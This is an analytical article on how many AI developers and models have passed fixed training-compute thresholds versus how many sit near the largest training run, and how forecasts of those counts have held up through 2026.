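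The number of developers within a factor of ten of the leader depends heavily on the few largest runs. In the mid-2025 data, the number is six. If Grok-3 is removed, GPT-4.5 becomes the largest run and the number rises to eight, because ByteDance and Mistral qualify again. (xAI still qualifies through Grok-2.) If all three models above 10^26 FLOP are removed, the largest run is Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, and 16 developers are within a factor of ten of it.

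The same three models determine whether the frontier looks concentrated or crowded in mid-2025, and the compute figure for one of them, Claude Opus 4, is speculative. A count of developers near the largest training run is best given with that run's name and size, because the count is hard to interpret without them.

A rumor about a single training run could easily distort the count. In late 2025, Transformer reported that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but called the claim dubious because other estimates were closer to 10^26. If the claim had been true, the near-frontier threshold in September 2025 would have been 10^26 FLOP instead of 5×10^25, and only xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic would have met it. This count again leaves out Google's newer models.

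A run that large was doubtful at the time for practical reasons. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10^27 run would take at least 200,000 chips, and likely more. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, so it would have had to use around half of them for three months, leaving too few to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 until 2027.

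### The largest runs of 2026

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still named the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Higher figures have appeared for two 2026 models. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, which Parekh cites, is nearly 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has not published a number for Mythos 5, but one outside commentator estimates 1.3×10^27 FLOP, based mainly on the hardware a lab would have had available.

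Anthropic could have done a run of that size. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known data center in mid-2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, the whole site would take about 54 days to do 1.3×10^27 FLOP. This capacity is weak evidence that Anthropic did such a run, but its disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP doesn't rule one out.

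The near-frontier count turns out to depend surprisingly little on which figure is right:

| Assumed largest run | A tenth of it | Developers within one order of magnitude | Within half an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 5: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 | nearly 10^26 | 4: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google | 2 to 4 |
| Mythos 5, 1.3×10^27 | 1.3×10^26 | 4: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google | 3 or 4 |

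For Google, and partly for Anthropic, these counts use the forum estimate of roughly 2 to 5×10^26 FLOP for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without that estimate, Google would be out of the second and third rows, because its largest figure from Epoch AI is 5.0×10^25, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Excluding Google would be strange, since it has more than enough chips and its models are among the best, so four is a better answer than three. Meta drops out because its largest figure, from April 2025, is 5.2×10^25 for Behemoth. If Meta has since trained a model with at least two and a half times that much compute, it belongs in every row.

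The count holds up because xAI's Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, is far enough above the thresholds to stay in the group even after a large surprise. Excluding it would take a run of more than 5×10^27 FLOP, about as much as all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed in three months. Google and Anthropic have smaller margins. At the bottom of the forum's range, a run of a little over 2×10^27 FLOP would exclude Google, and Anthropic too if someone else had done the run.

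With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, a tenth of the frontier is almost exactly 10^26 FLOP, the higher of the two fixed thresholds. For now, the four developers above 10^26 are therefore practically the same as the four near the frontier. At the end of 2023, the three developers above 10^25 were also the three near the frontier.

The number of developers past the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is harder to establish for 2026. At least thirteen have passed it, because a developer that has done so stays on the list. But the list stops at September 2025, and strong results are no longer good evidence of a large training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a strong 2026 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took only about 7.5×10^24 FLOP if Magic's comparison is right, which would leave DeepSeek below the threshold.

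### The largest run and the best model

The developer with the largest run doesn't necessarily have the best model. For example, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the work a developer does on a model after pretraining to make it more useful.

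Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and compute used for post-training began to improve models much more. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

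According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because it was short of time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each of which costs more, and requires high-quality data that takes time to collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

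Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold each year. Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other labs.

More recent results show the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and Epoch AI tracks the models that set a new record on it. From November 2025 to June 2026 the record passed from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a series of four OpenAI models and then to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. xAI had the largest known run for that whole period but set no records, so a developer has not needed the most compute to lead. So far, though, the leaders have all come from the handful of developers with very large runs, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic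 are all in the near-frontier group for 2026.

Post-training also makes it harder to say what the largest run is. A lab can use a very large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. If it should, some models that seem to have used modest compute would be much closer to the frontier.

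Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It reasoned that developers were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pretraining, and that they would then need larger runs to keep improving. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. If the New York Times figure is right, GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as much.

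## Why the two counts move apart

By September 2025, 13 developers had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP, but only 5 had trained one with at least 5×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the compute of the largest run, Grok 4. The other 8 fell between the two thresholds. Once the largest run is above 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of it is above 10^25 FLOP, and the difference between the two counts is the number of developers whose largest run falls between the thresholds.

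A developer can enter the band from below, by passing 10^25 FLOP, or from above, when the rising upper threshold overtakes it. As long as the largest run keeps growing, a developer can move above the band only by increasing its training compute faster than the leader does, so the number of developers in the band tends to rise.

### Six developers over two years

Suppose a leader's largest run is 5×10^25 FLOP, and the largest runs of five followers are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of that. The leader's largest run grows 5x a year, or 25x over two years, while each follower's grows 3x a year, or 9x over two years. The last column of the table shows the result if all six grow 5x a year instead.

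| Developer | Start (FLOP) | After two years, followers at 3x | After two years, everyone at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5.0×10^25 | 1.25×10^27 | 1.25×10^27 |
| 1/2 of leader | 2.5×10^25 | 2.3×10^26 | 6.3×10^26 |
| 1/4 | 1.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | 3.1×10^26 |
| 1/8 | 6.3×10^24 | 5.6×10^25 | 1.6×10^26 |
| 1/16 | 3.1×10^24 | 2.8×10^25 | 7.8×10^25 |
| 1/32 | 1.6×10^24 | 1.4×10^25 | 3.9×10^25 |
| **A tenth of the largest run** | 5.0×10^24 | 1.25×10^26 | 1.25×10^26 |
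| **Developers at 10^25 or more** | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| **Developers within a factor of ten** | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The fixed count doubles from 3 to 6 in both cases. The near-frontier count falls from 4 to 2 when the followers grow more slowly than the leader, but stays at 4 when everyone grows at the same rate, because multiplying every run's compute by 25 leaves the ratios between runs unchanged.

The fixed count depends on how fast the followers grow, while the near-frontier count depends on how fast they grow compared with the leader. At 3x a year, a developer needs to start with about 1.1×10^24 FLOP to pass 10^25 within two years, and all six start with at least that much. But a follower growing 3x a year falls behind the leader by a factor of 5/3 each year, or 2.8 over two years, so it has to start within a factor of 3.6 of the leader to finish within a factor of ten. Only the follower that starts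 at half the leader's size does. The one that starts at a quarter ends up 11 times smaller than the leader. If the same rates continue, no follower will be within a factor of ten of the leader after a little more than three years.

The assumption that leaders grow faster has some support. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argued that spending on AI training had grown mostly among the developers that already spent the most. OpenAI's training cost, for example, rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million or so for GPT-4 three years later. But OpenAI was one of the leaders in that period, so its growth is little evidence of how fast smaller developers were growing.

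### A formula for any number of developers

Real developers aren't evenly spaced, but a simple formula can approximate how many there are above any given size c:

number of developers above c = A × (largest run / c)^a

A is the number of developers at the size of the largest run. It is usually about 1 but can be higher if several developers are close together at the top. The exponent a describes how quickly the count rises as the threshold falls. Each tenfold drop in c multiplies the count by 10^a, so the count grows tenfold if a = 1 and stays the same if a = 0.

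For the fixed count, c stays the same while the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, so the count grows by a factor of g^a each year. For the near-frontier count, c is a tenth of the largest run, so the formula gives A × 10^a, which stays constant because it doesn't depend on the size of the largest run.

| a | Near-frontier count if A = 1 | Yearly growth of fixed count, g = 5 | Yearly growth of fixed count, g = 3 |
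|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.2x | 1.7x |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | 2.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 10 | 5x | 3x |

These growth rates assume that A and a stay constant, which in effect means that the followers keep pace with the leader. If the followers' compute grows by a smaller factor f each year, the fixed count is multiplied by f^a a year, and the near-frontier count by (f/g)^a a year until only the leader is left. With a = 0.5, f = 3 and g = 5, the fixed count still grows 1.7x a year while the near-frontier count shrinks by 23% a year.

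The formula fits September 2025 well. That month, 2 developers were within half an order of magnitude of Grok 4 and 9 were within one and a half orders, which gives a ≈ 0.65 and A just under 1. With those values, the formula predicts about 4 developers within one order of magnitude, 3 above 10^26 FLOP and 12 above 10^25. The actual numbers were 5, 3 and 13.

The formula also roughly matches the overall change since the end of 2023. The largest run grew tenfold, so with a = 0.65 the fixed count should have grown about 4.5-fold, and it went from 3 to 13. But the formula's timing is badly wrong. The count rose from 3 to 11 during 2024, when the largest run didn't grow at all, and by only two in 2025, when the largest run grew tenfold. Both A and a changed over the period because the followers scaled up mainly in 2024 and the leader in 2025.

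With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, the same values give about 4 developers above 10^26, which matches the late-2026 count. They also give about 19 above 10^25, compared with the 13 known by September 2025.

Developers could also be spread evenly across orders of magnitude of compute, rather than following a power law. The six-developer example has about 3.3 developers per order of magnitude. Under equal growth, the fixed count then rises by about 2.3 developers a year (3.3 × log10 5), instead of multiplying by a constant factor, until every developer has passed the threshold. Kumar and Manning assume a spread close to this for models, which is one reason their fixed counts grow more slowly than an exponential. With only a dozen or so developers, it's hard to tell the two shapes apart over a year or two.

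### Turning a compute gap into a time gap

The time it takes to grow by a given factor is

years = log(factor) / log(yearly growth)

If the leader's compute grows 5x a year, a developer with a tenth as much has what the leader had 1.4 years ago. If the developer's compute grows only 3x a year, it will take 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader's largest run will be 29 times as large as it is now.

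The follower's lag is therefore 1.4 years at its current size and 2.1 years at ten times that size. It would be 1.4 years at both sizes if the follower also grew 5x a year. At 3x, the follower falls almost four months further behind each year. A single lag figure can be misleading without the run size at which it was measured.

The conversion from compute to time also depends on how fast the leader's compute is growing. A tenfold gap equals a lag of 1.4 years if the leader's compute grows 5x a year, 2.1 years at 3x and 3.3 years at 2x, so the same gap in compute means a longer lag if the leader slows down.

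If a follower grows faster than the leader, the number that matters is the ratio of their growth rates:

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(follower's growth / leader's growth)

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) has an extreme case. Some small companies train models by pooling chips in many places over the internet. The largest such pretraining runs took about 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 took, but the scale of these projects had grown about 20x a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculated that at 20x against 5x they would need five and a half years to catch up. (The formula gives 5.0 years for a gap of exactly 1,000, and five and a half for a gap of about 2,000.)

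These projects would join the fixed count well before the count of organizations near the frontier. At 20x a year, the largest of them would pass 10^25 FLOP in one to two years and come within a factor of ten of the leader in three to five. Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, but passing 10^25 looks much more feasible. The protein-simulation project folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

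Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year, while OpenAI's is growing 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's median estimates. If capacity grew in line with spending, Anthropic would catch up in about 16 months. It could take longer if Anthropic is paying a premium for some of the chips it rents.

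These calculations assume smooth growth, but developers make large training runs only occasionally. The formulas are therefore better for comparing developers over several years than for predicting either count in a particular month.

### When the pattern breaks

**The leader slows or stops.** If the leader in the six-developer example trains nothing larger for a year while the followers' runs grow 3x, the developer that started at half the leader's size ends up with the largest run. The fixed count rises from 3 to 4 and the near-frontier count from 4 to 5. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2024.

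One reason the leader could slow again is that there is a limit to how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach the nine-month economic limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 2.9x, slightly below the followers' rate in the example. Developers could compensate by using more chips for each run.

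But the supply of chips is limited too. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Training runs that grow 5x a year therefore take up a larger share of that capacity each year, unless they last longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which two leading developers use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

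After that, the leaders can't grow much faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. The near-frontier count could therefore fall for several years while the leaders take a larger share of the chips, and then level off.

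A leading developer can also hold off on using more compute, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. This affects the count only if no other developer does a larger training run in the meantime.

**A newcomer enters near the top.** If a seventh developer joins the example with a run of 2×10^25 FLOP, both counts rise by one. If it joins with 5×10^26, the fixed count still rises from 3 to 4, but the near-frontier count drops from 4 to 2 because the newcomer has raised the near-frontier threshold tenfold. Kumar and Manning name xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral as relative newcomers that had joined OpenAI and Google at the frontier. xAI later raised the near-frontier threshold with Grok-3.

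A newcomer doesn't need the most chips to carry out the largest training run. Epoch AI estimated that xAI had the least computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of OpenAI's total. Yet xAI had the largest known training run. The five developers' capacities were within a factor of about three of each other, so one that devoted an unusually large share of its chips to a single run could overtake the others.

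**A developer exits or merges.** An exit, such as Inflection AI's, lowers the fixed count only if that count is limited to active developers. A merger can raise the near-frontier count while lowering the fixed count. In the example, suppose the developers at 1/4 and 1/8 of the leader's size merge at the start and pool their compute, for a total of 3/8. After two years at 3x growth, the combined developer has 1.7×10^26 FLOP and is near the frontier, though neither developer would have been alone. The near-frontier count is then 3 instead of 2, and the fixed count is 5 instead of 6.

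xAI's merger into SpaceX, which joined an AI developer to a rocket company, changed neither count. The rental deal that came later may matter more. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That increases what Anthropic can train and reduces what xAI can train, at least until xAI finishes expanding Colossus 2.

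**A government may set a threshold above the frontier.** In January 2025, the US government issued a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No known model had reached it at the time, though 15 developers were within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said the largest runs had likely passed that level.

A count for a threshold like this starts at zero, below the near-frontier count, and the two are equal when the largest run reaches ten times the threshold. If the threshold is twice the largest run and that run grows 5x a year, no organization passes it for about five months. The fixed count can exceed the near-frontier count only after another 17 months.

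The two counts match when the largest training run is about ten times the threshold. For the 10^26 FLOP threshold, that means a run of 10^27, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, so the two counts now match. For the 10^25 threshold, it means a run of 10^26. Grok-3 took the largest run from below that size to above it in one step, so the near-frontier count went from well above the fixed count to well below it without settling at the same number. The counts will stay close only if the largest run stops growing near ten times the threshold, or if regulators keep raising the threshold in step with it.

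### Concentrating and diffusing at once

In the six-developer example, AI training becomes both more concentrated and more widespread. The leader's run starts with 51% of the compute in the six largest runs, and its share rises to 74% after two years in which the followers grow more slowly. Over the same two years, the smallest developer's run grows ninefold, and the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP doubles.

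In Epoch AI's data, the number of notable models with a compute estimate has grown about 18% a year since 2010, compared with 11% for models near the frontier. More models are near the frontier than before, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

Pilz and colleagues similarly conclude that the leaders can keep building more capable models than everyone else, even as others gain access to what the leaders had before. Cheaper hardware gives developers more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms give them more performance per FLOP. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model (the *performance effect*), and the leaders benefit from this too.

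As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed compute threshold undercounts the developers that can reach it. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited by Epoch AI range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. After one year in the six-developer example, 4 developers have passed 10^25 FLOP, but 5, or all 6 at the higher estimate, could match what 10^25 FLOP would have achieved at the start of the year. The near-frontier count doesn't change if every developer gets the same improvements.

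That proviso is doubtful. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers had become reluctant to publish their methods, which would make their real advantage larger than the compute gap indicates. But smaller developers can also have better methods, as Magic's comparison with DeepSeek suggests.

The value of a compute lead also depends on the task. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so ten times the compute adds almost nothing, and smaller developers catch up. In algorithmic trading, a firm profits by being slightly faster than its rivals, so even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

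## Forecasts of both counts and how they have held up

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many AI models would pass fixed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They also expected 14 to 16 new models each year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. Five weeks later, Epoch AI projected 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

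Both forecasts are for the number of models, not organizations. For 10^25 FLOP, they were on track when the last good count came out in mid-2025. For 10^26 FLOP, they look too high. About eight known models have probably passed that level by December 2026, while the forecasts imply 20 to 30.

### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute used for AI and divide it up. They assume the total grows about 4.1x a year, which they get by weighting two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x, with most of the weight on the lower one. They then estimate how much of the total goes to training rather than to running finished models for users.

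The next input is the *largest model share*, the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. Multiplying this share by the year's training compute gives the size of that run. Kumar and Manning also read the share as a ceiling on the number of actors at the top, so a share of 50% leaves room for two. The real number would be lower, since smaller models also use some of the compute.

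The last input determines how training compute is divided among models of different sizes. On a log-log plot, the share of compute used by all models up to a given size rises with that size in a nearly straight line. The line's slope, called the allocation gradient, is close to 1. If it were exactly 1, models less than a tenth the size of the largest would together use a tenth of the compute.

This is enough to work out roughly how many models are near the frontier. Suppose the largest run takes 15% of the year's training compute, so the total is 6.7 times the largest run. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest use nine tenths of that, or 6.0 times the largest run. With a slope of 1, the average model in this range is 0.39 times the size of the largest, so there are 6.0 / 0.39 ≈ 15 of them. In general,

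models within one order of magnitude ≈ 2.3 / largest model share

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. A share of 15 or 16% gives 14 or 15 models, about what Kumar and Manning forecast.

Total compute doesn't appear in this formula, so if the largest model share stays in the same range, the number of models near the frontier stays about the same however fast compute grows. The steady count of 14 to 16 models a year therefore mostly follows from assuming a stable share, and isn't separate evidence that the frontier will stay that crowded.

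The number of models above a fixed compute threshold does depend on how fast the largest training run grows. If 15 new models appear each year per order of magnitude of training compute, the number of new models above a threshold each year is about 15 times the number of orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run. The table is calculated for a largest run of 3×10^26 FLOP in 2025, a little below the estimates for Grok-3, growing 4.1x a year.

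| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0×10^26 | 22 | 7 |
| 2026 | 1.2×10^27 | 31 | 16 |
| 2027 | 5.0×10^27 | 41 | 26 |
| 2028 | 2.1×10^28 | 50 | 35 |
| **Total by end of 2028, with the 21 from before 2025** | | **165** | **84** |

The 21 earlier models are the ones on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that were released before 2025; Kumar and Manning cited 24. The totals almost match Kumar and Manning's medians of 165 and 81, although their full calculation uses ranges for the inputs. Each year adds about nine more new models than the year before, because the largest run moves another 0.6 orders of magnitude away from the threshold.

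### The test on 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning tested their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023 and comparing the results with the models they had observed. The short formula shows what such a test depends on. They give the largest model share for three of those years:

| Year | Largest model share | Formula | Observed within one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 46% | 5 | 7 |
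| 2022 | 15% | 15 | 16 |
| 2023 | 37% | 6 | 11 |

The formula ranks the years correctly and is close for 2022, but its figure for 2023 is much too low. Most of that error comes from timing, because Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the year's largest model, came out only in December. Five models from 2023 were near the frontier when measured against Gemini 1.0 Ultra, close to the formula's six.

This check is also easier than forecasting because it uses shares that nobody knew until the year was over. In these three years the share ranged from 15% to 46%, enough to change the near-frontier count by a factor of three.

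The split of compute between training and other uses is another weak point. Labs use much of their compute for experiments that never lead to a released model. If those experiments count as training, the method will overestimate the number of models.

### Epoch AI's six inputs

Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run, then worked down to smaller ones. It based the size of the largest run on the cost of the computing cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. Its other inputs were the total number of notable models per year, the number with more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and the historical distribution of compute across models.

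The starting values give a sensible answer for early 2025. Epoch AI assumes a cluster costing about $3 billion, with H100 chips at $24,000 to $48,000 each including servers and networking. At $36,000 each, that buys about 83,000 chips. With 16-bit precision, 40% utilization and a run of 100 days,

83,000 × (9.9×10^14) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 2.8×10^26 FLOP

which is somewhat below Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3. In the median case, Epoch AI expects the computing speed per dollar to improve 1.3x a year and the length of the largest run to grow about 13% a year at first.

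To get from the largest training run to a count of models, Epoch AI takes all the notable models from 2010 to 2024 and expresses the training compute of each as a fraction of the frontier. It adjusts this distribution so that the right number of models fall within a factor of ten of the frontier. Then, for each year, it draws as many models from the distribution as it expects and counts those above the threshold.

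Epoch AI varied three of the inputs to create three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| **Models above 10^26 by start of 2027** | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
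| **Models above 10^26 by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the count above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later and 80 by 2028. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they were already building but invest no further, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation soon and spread their money across many developers.

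The near-frontier figures of 3, 11 and 56 are assumptions in the forecast. The 3 is the historical median, and the 11 extends the growth trend since 2010. The 56 comes from assuming that 18% of notable models will be near the frontier. Epoch AI chose 18% mainly to agree with an earlier staff forecast, whose average 90th percentile was 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. So the top scenario partly reflects what the staff already considered the high end.

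Epoch AI also checked whether there would be enough electricity for all this training. Its first projections needed more than would be available, so it lowered the assumed cost of the largest 2030 cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one, which gave the figures in the table. The aggressive scenario would still need about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, around the highest outside forecast for all AI data centers. Epoch AI considers this plausible but unlikely.

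### Why the number near the frontier soon stops mattering

The near-frontier input has a large effect on Epoch AI's count above 10^26 FLOP in 2025 but little effect by 2030, because the frontier has moved so far by then.

When the largest run is 4.6×10^26 FLOP, every model above 10^26 is within a factor of five of it, so assuming 3 models near the frontier instead of 11 removes most of the models that could have passed 10^26. Once the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP, the near-frontier group begins at 10^27, ten times the threshold. Moving a model out of that group then usually leaves it above 10^26, so the number of models above the threshold barely changes.

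By 2030, the predicted count depends more on the total number of notable models and how compute is distributed among them. Epoch AI found that this distribution varied a lot from year to year. Switching between the 2010 and 2017 distributions can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. With data up to 2022, its prediction of the number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across four high thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. These results are decent for a five-year period that included the arrival of large language models, but an error of 5 is large when the true count is in single digits. The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not check whether Epoch AI can forecast investment.

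### How much the two forecasts agree

Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 about a year earlier and 235 in 2030. If the count grew steadily between those dates, it would be around 140 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval but near the top.

The forecasts are also closer on concentration than they first appear. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all of a year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so the largest model's share is about 20%. With that share, the short formula gives 11 or 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and Epoch AI's own input for 2030 is 11.

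This agreement isn't strong evidence that either forecast is right, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models and extend similar growth trends. A change that made one forecast wrong would probably make the other wrong too. They differ in what they hold constant. Kumar and Manning keep the largest model share and the allocation gradient within historical ranges and derive the near-frontier count from them. Epoch AI keeps the general shape of the historical distribution and sets the near-frontier count by hand.

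The forecasts' intervals also mean different things. Epoch AI's 80% intervals cover only uncertainty about the inputs that stay the same in every scenario. They exclude investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier, so the spread between the scenarios better shows how uncertain the forecast is.

Neither count includes every model. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a specific compute estimate. It warns that for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection. If the largest training run passes 10^28 FLOP in 2028 as projected, the warning will also apply to the 10^26 threshold, and even more to 10^25.

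### Checking the forecasts in December 2026

The 10^25 FLOP forecast closely matched the count in mid-2025. The simplified version of Kumar and Manning's calculation gives about 32 models by then, and Epoch AI listed 33. Epoch AI's list was still unchanged in November 2026, so there is no comparable count for checking the calculation's figure of about 74 by the end of 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that people expected tens more models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. That would fit the forecast, but it is also an expectation rather than a count.

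The simplified calculation gives a forecast of about 23 models over 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's median scenario gives about 30. On the estimates given earlier, eight models have probably passed that threshold: Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. Several of these are uncertain, and the total is slightly below even Epoch AI's conservative scenario.

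The gap with Kumar and Manning seems to exist because fewer models than they expected were trained just below the size of the largest ones. The size of the largest run doesn't explain it. Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, was larger than the simplified calculation assumes for 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27, is only a little smaller than it assumes for 2026. With the actual sizes, the calculation gives about 25 models.

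Some of those models may never have been trained, but certainly part of the reason they are missing is that developers haven't disclosed how large their models are. The co-chairs of Stanford HAI's 2026 index write that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Google's and OpenAI's newest models could easily include several above 10^26 FLOP that outsiders can't identify.

A lack of chips wouldn't have prevented that, since OpenAI alone had enough at the end of 2025 to do dozens of 10^26 FLOP training runs in three months.

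But there would have to be many undisclosed models to close the gap. Only about four developers are known to work at this scale, so each would need to have trained another four to six models beyond the eight listed to reach a total of 23 to 30. Variants of the same base model wouldn't count under Epoch AI's rules. For Anthropic, a number that high is hard to reconcile with its disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

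Evidence also suggests that labs chose not to train more models of this size. According to Transformer, they put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that a lab should be sure of its algorithms before committing to a long and expensive pretraining run. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. According to the forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and especially GPT-5 were smaller than the best size for the pretraining compute available in 2024.

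Most of the shortfall above 10^26 FLOP is probably real, though it looks bigger than it is because developers disclose less than they used to. Above 10^25 FLOP, it's impossible to tell whether there is a shortfall, because models of that size no longer stand out and few developers publish enough to estimate a model's training compute.

The near-frontier forecast has held up better. Nine models from 2025 were probably within a factor of ten of the largest training run when they came out: Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.0 Pro qualifies because it came out just before Grok-3 raised the cutoff. Five more models might qualify but have no compute estimate: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 3 and GPT-5. The 2025 count is therefore probably between 9 and 14, which puts the forecast of 14 to 16 at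 or slightly above the top of that range. The 2026 forecast can't be checked yet because too few of that year's models have a compute estimate.

The 4.1x annual growth in compute that Kumar and Manning assumed now looks too high for the coming years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5x a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6x for the past year's growth in compute capacity. If the largest run also grew only 2.6x a year from 2025, the simplified calculation would give 66 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 84, and 147 above 10^25 instead of 165. A shortage of models near the top would lower the forecast more. With five models per order of magnitude instead of 15, the 10^26 figure would drop from 84 to 28.

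### How many developers is that?

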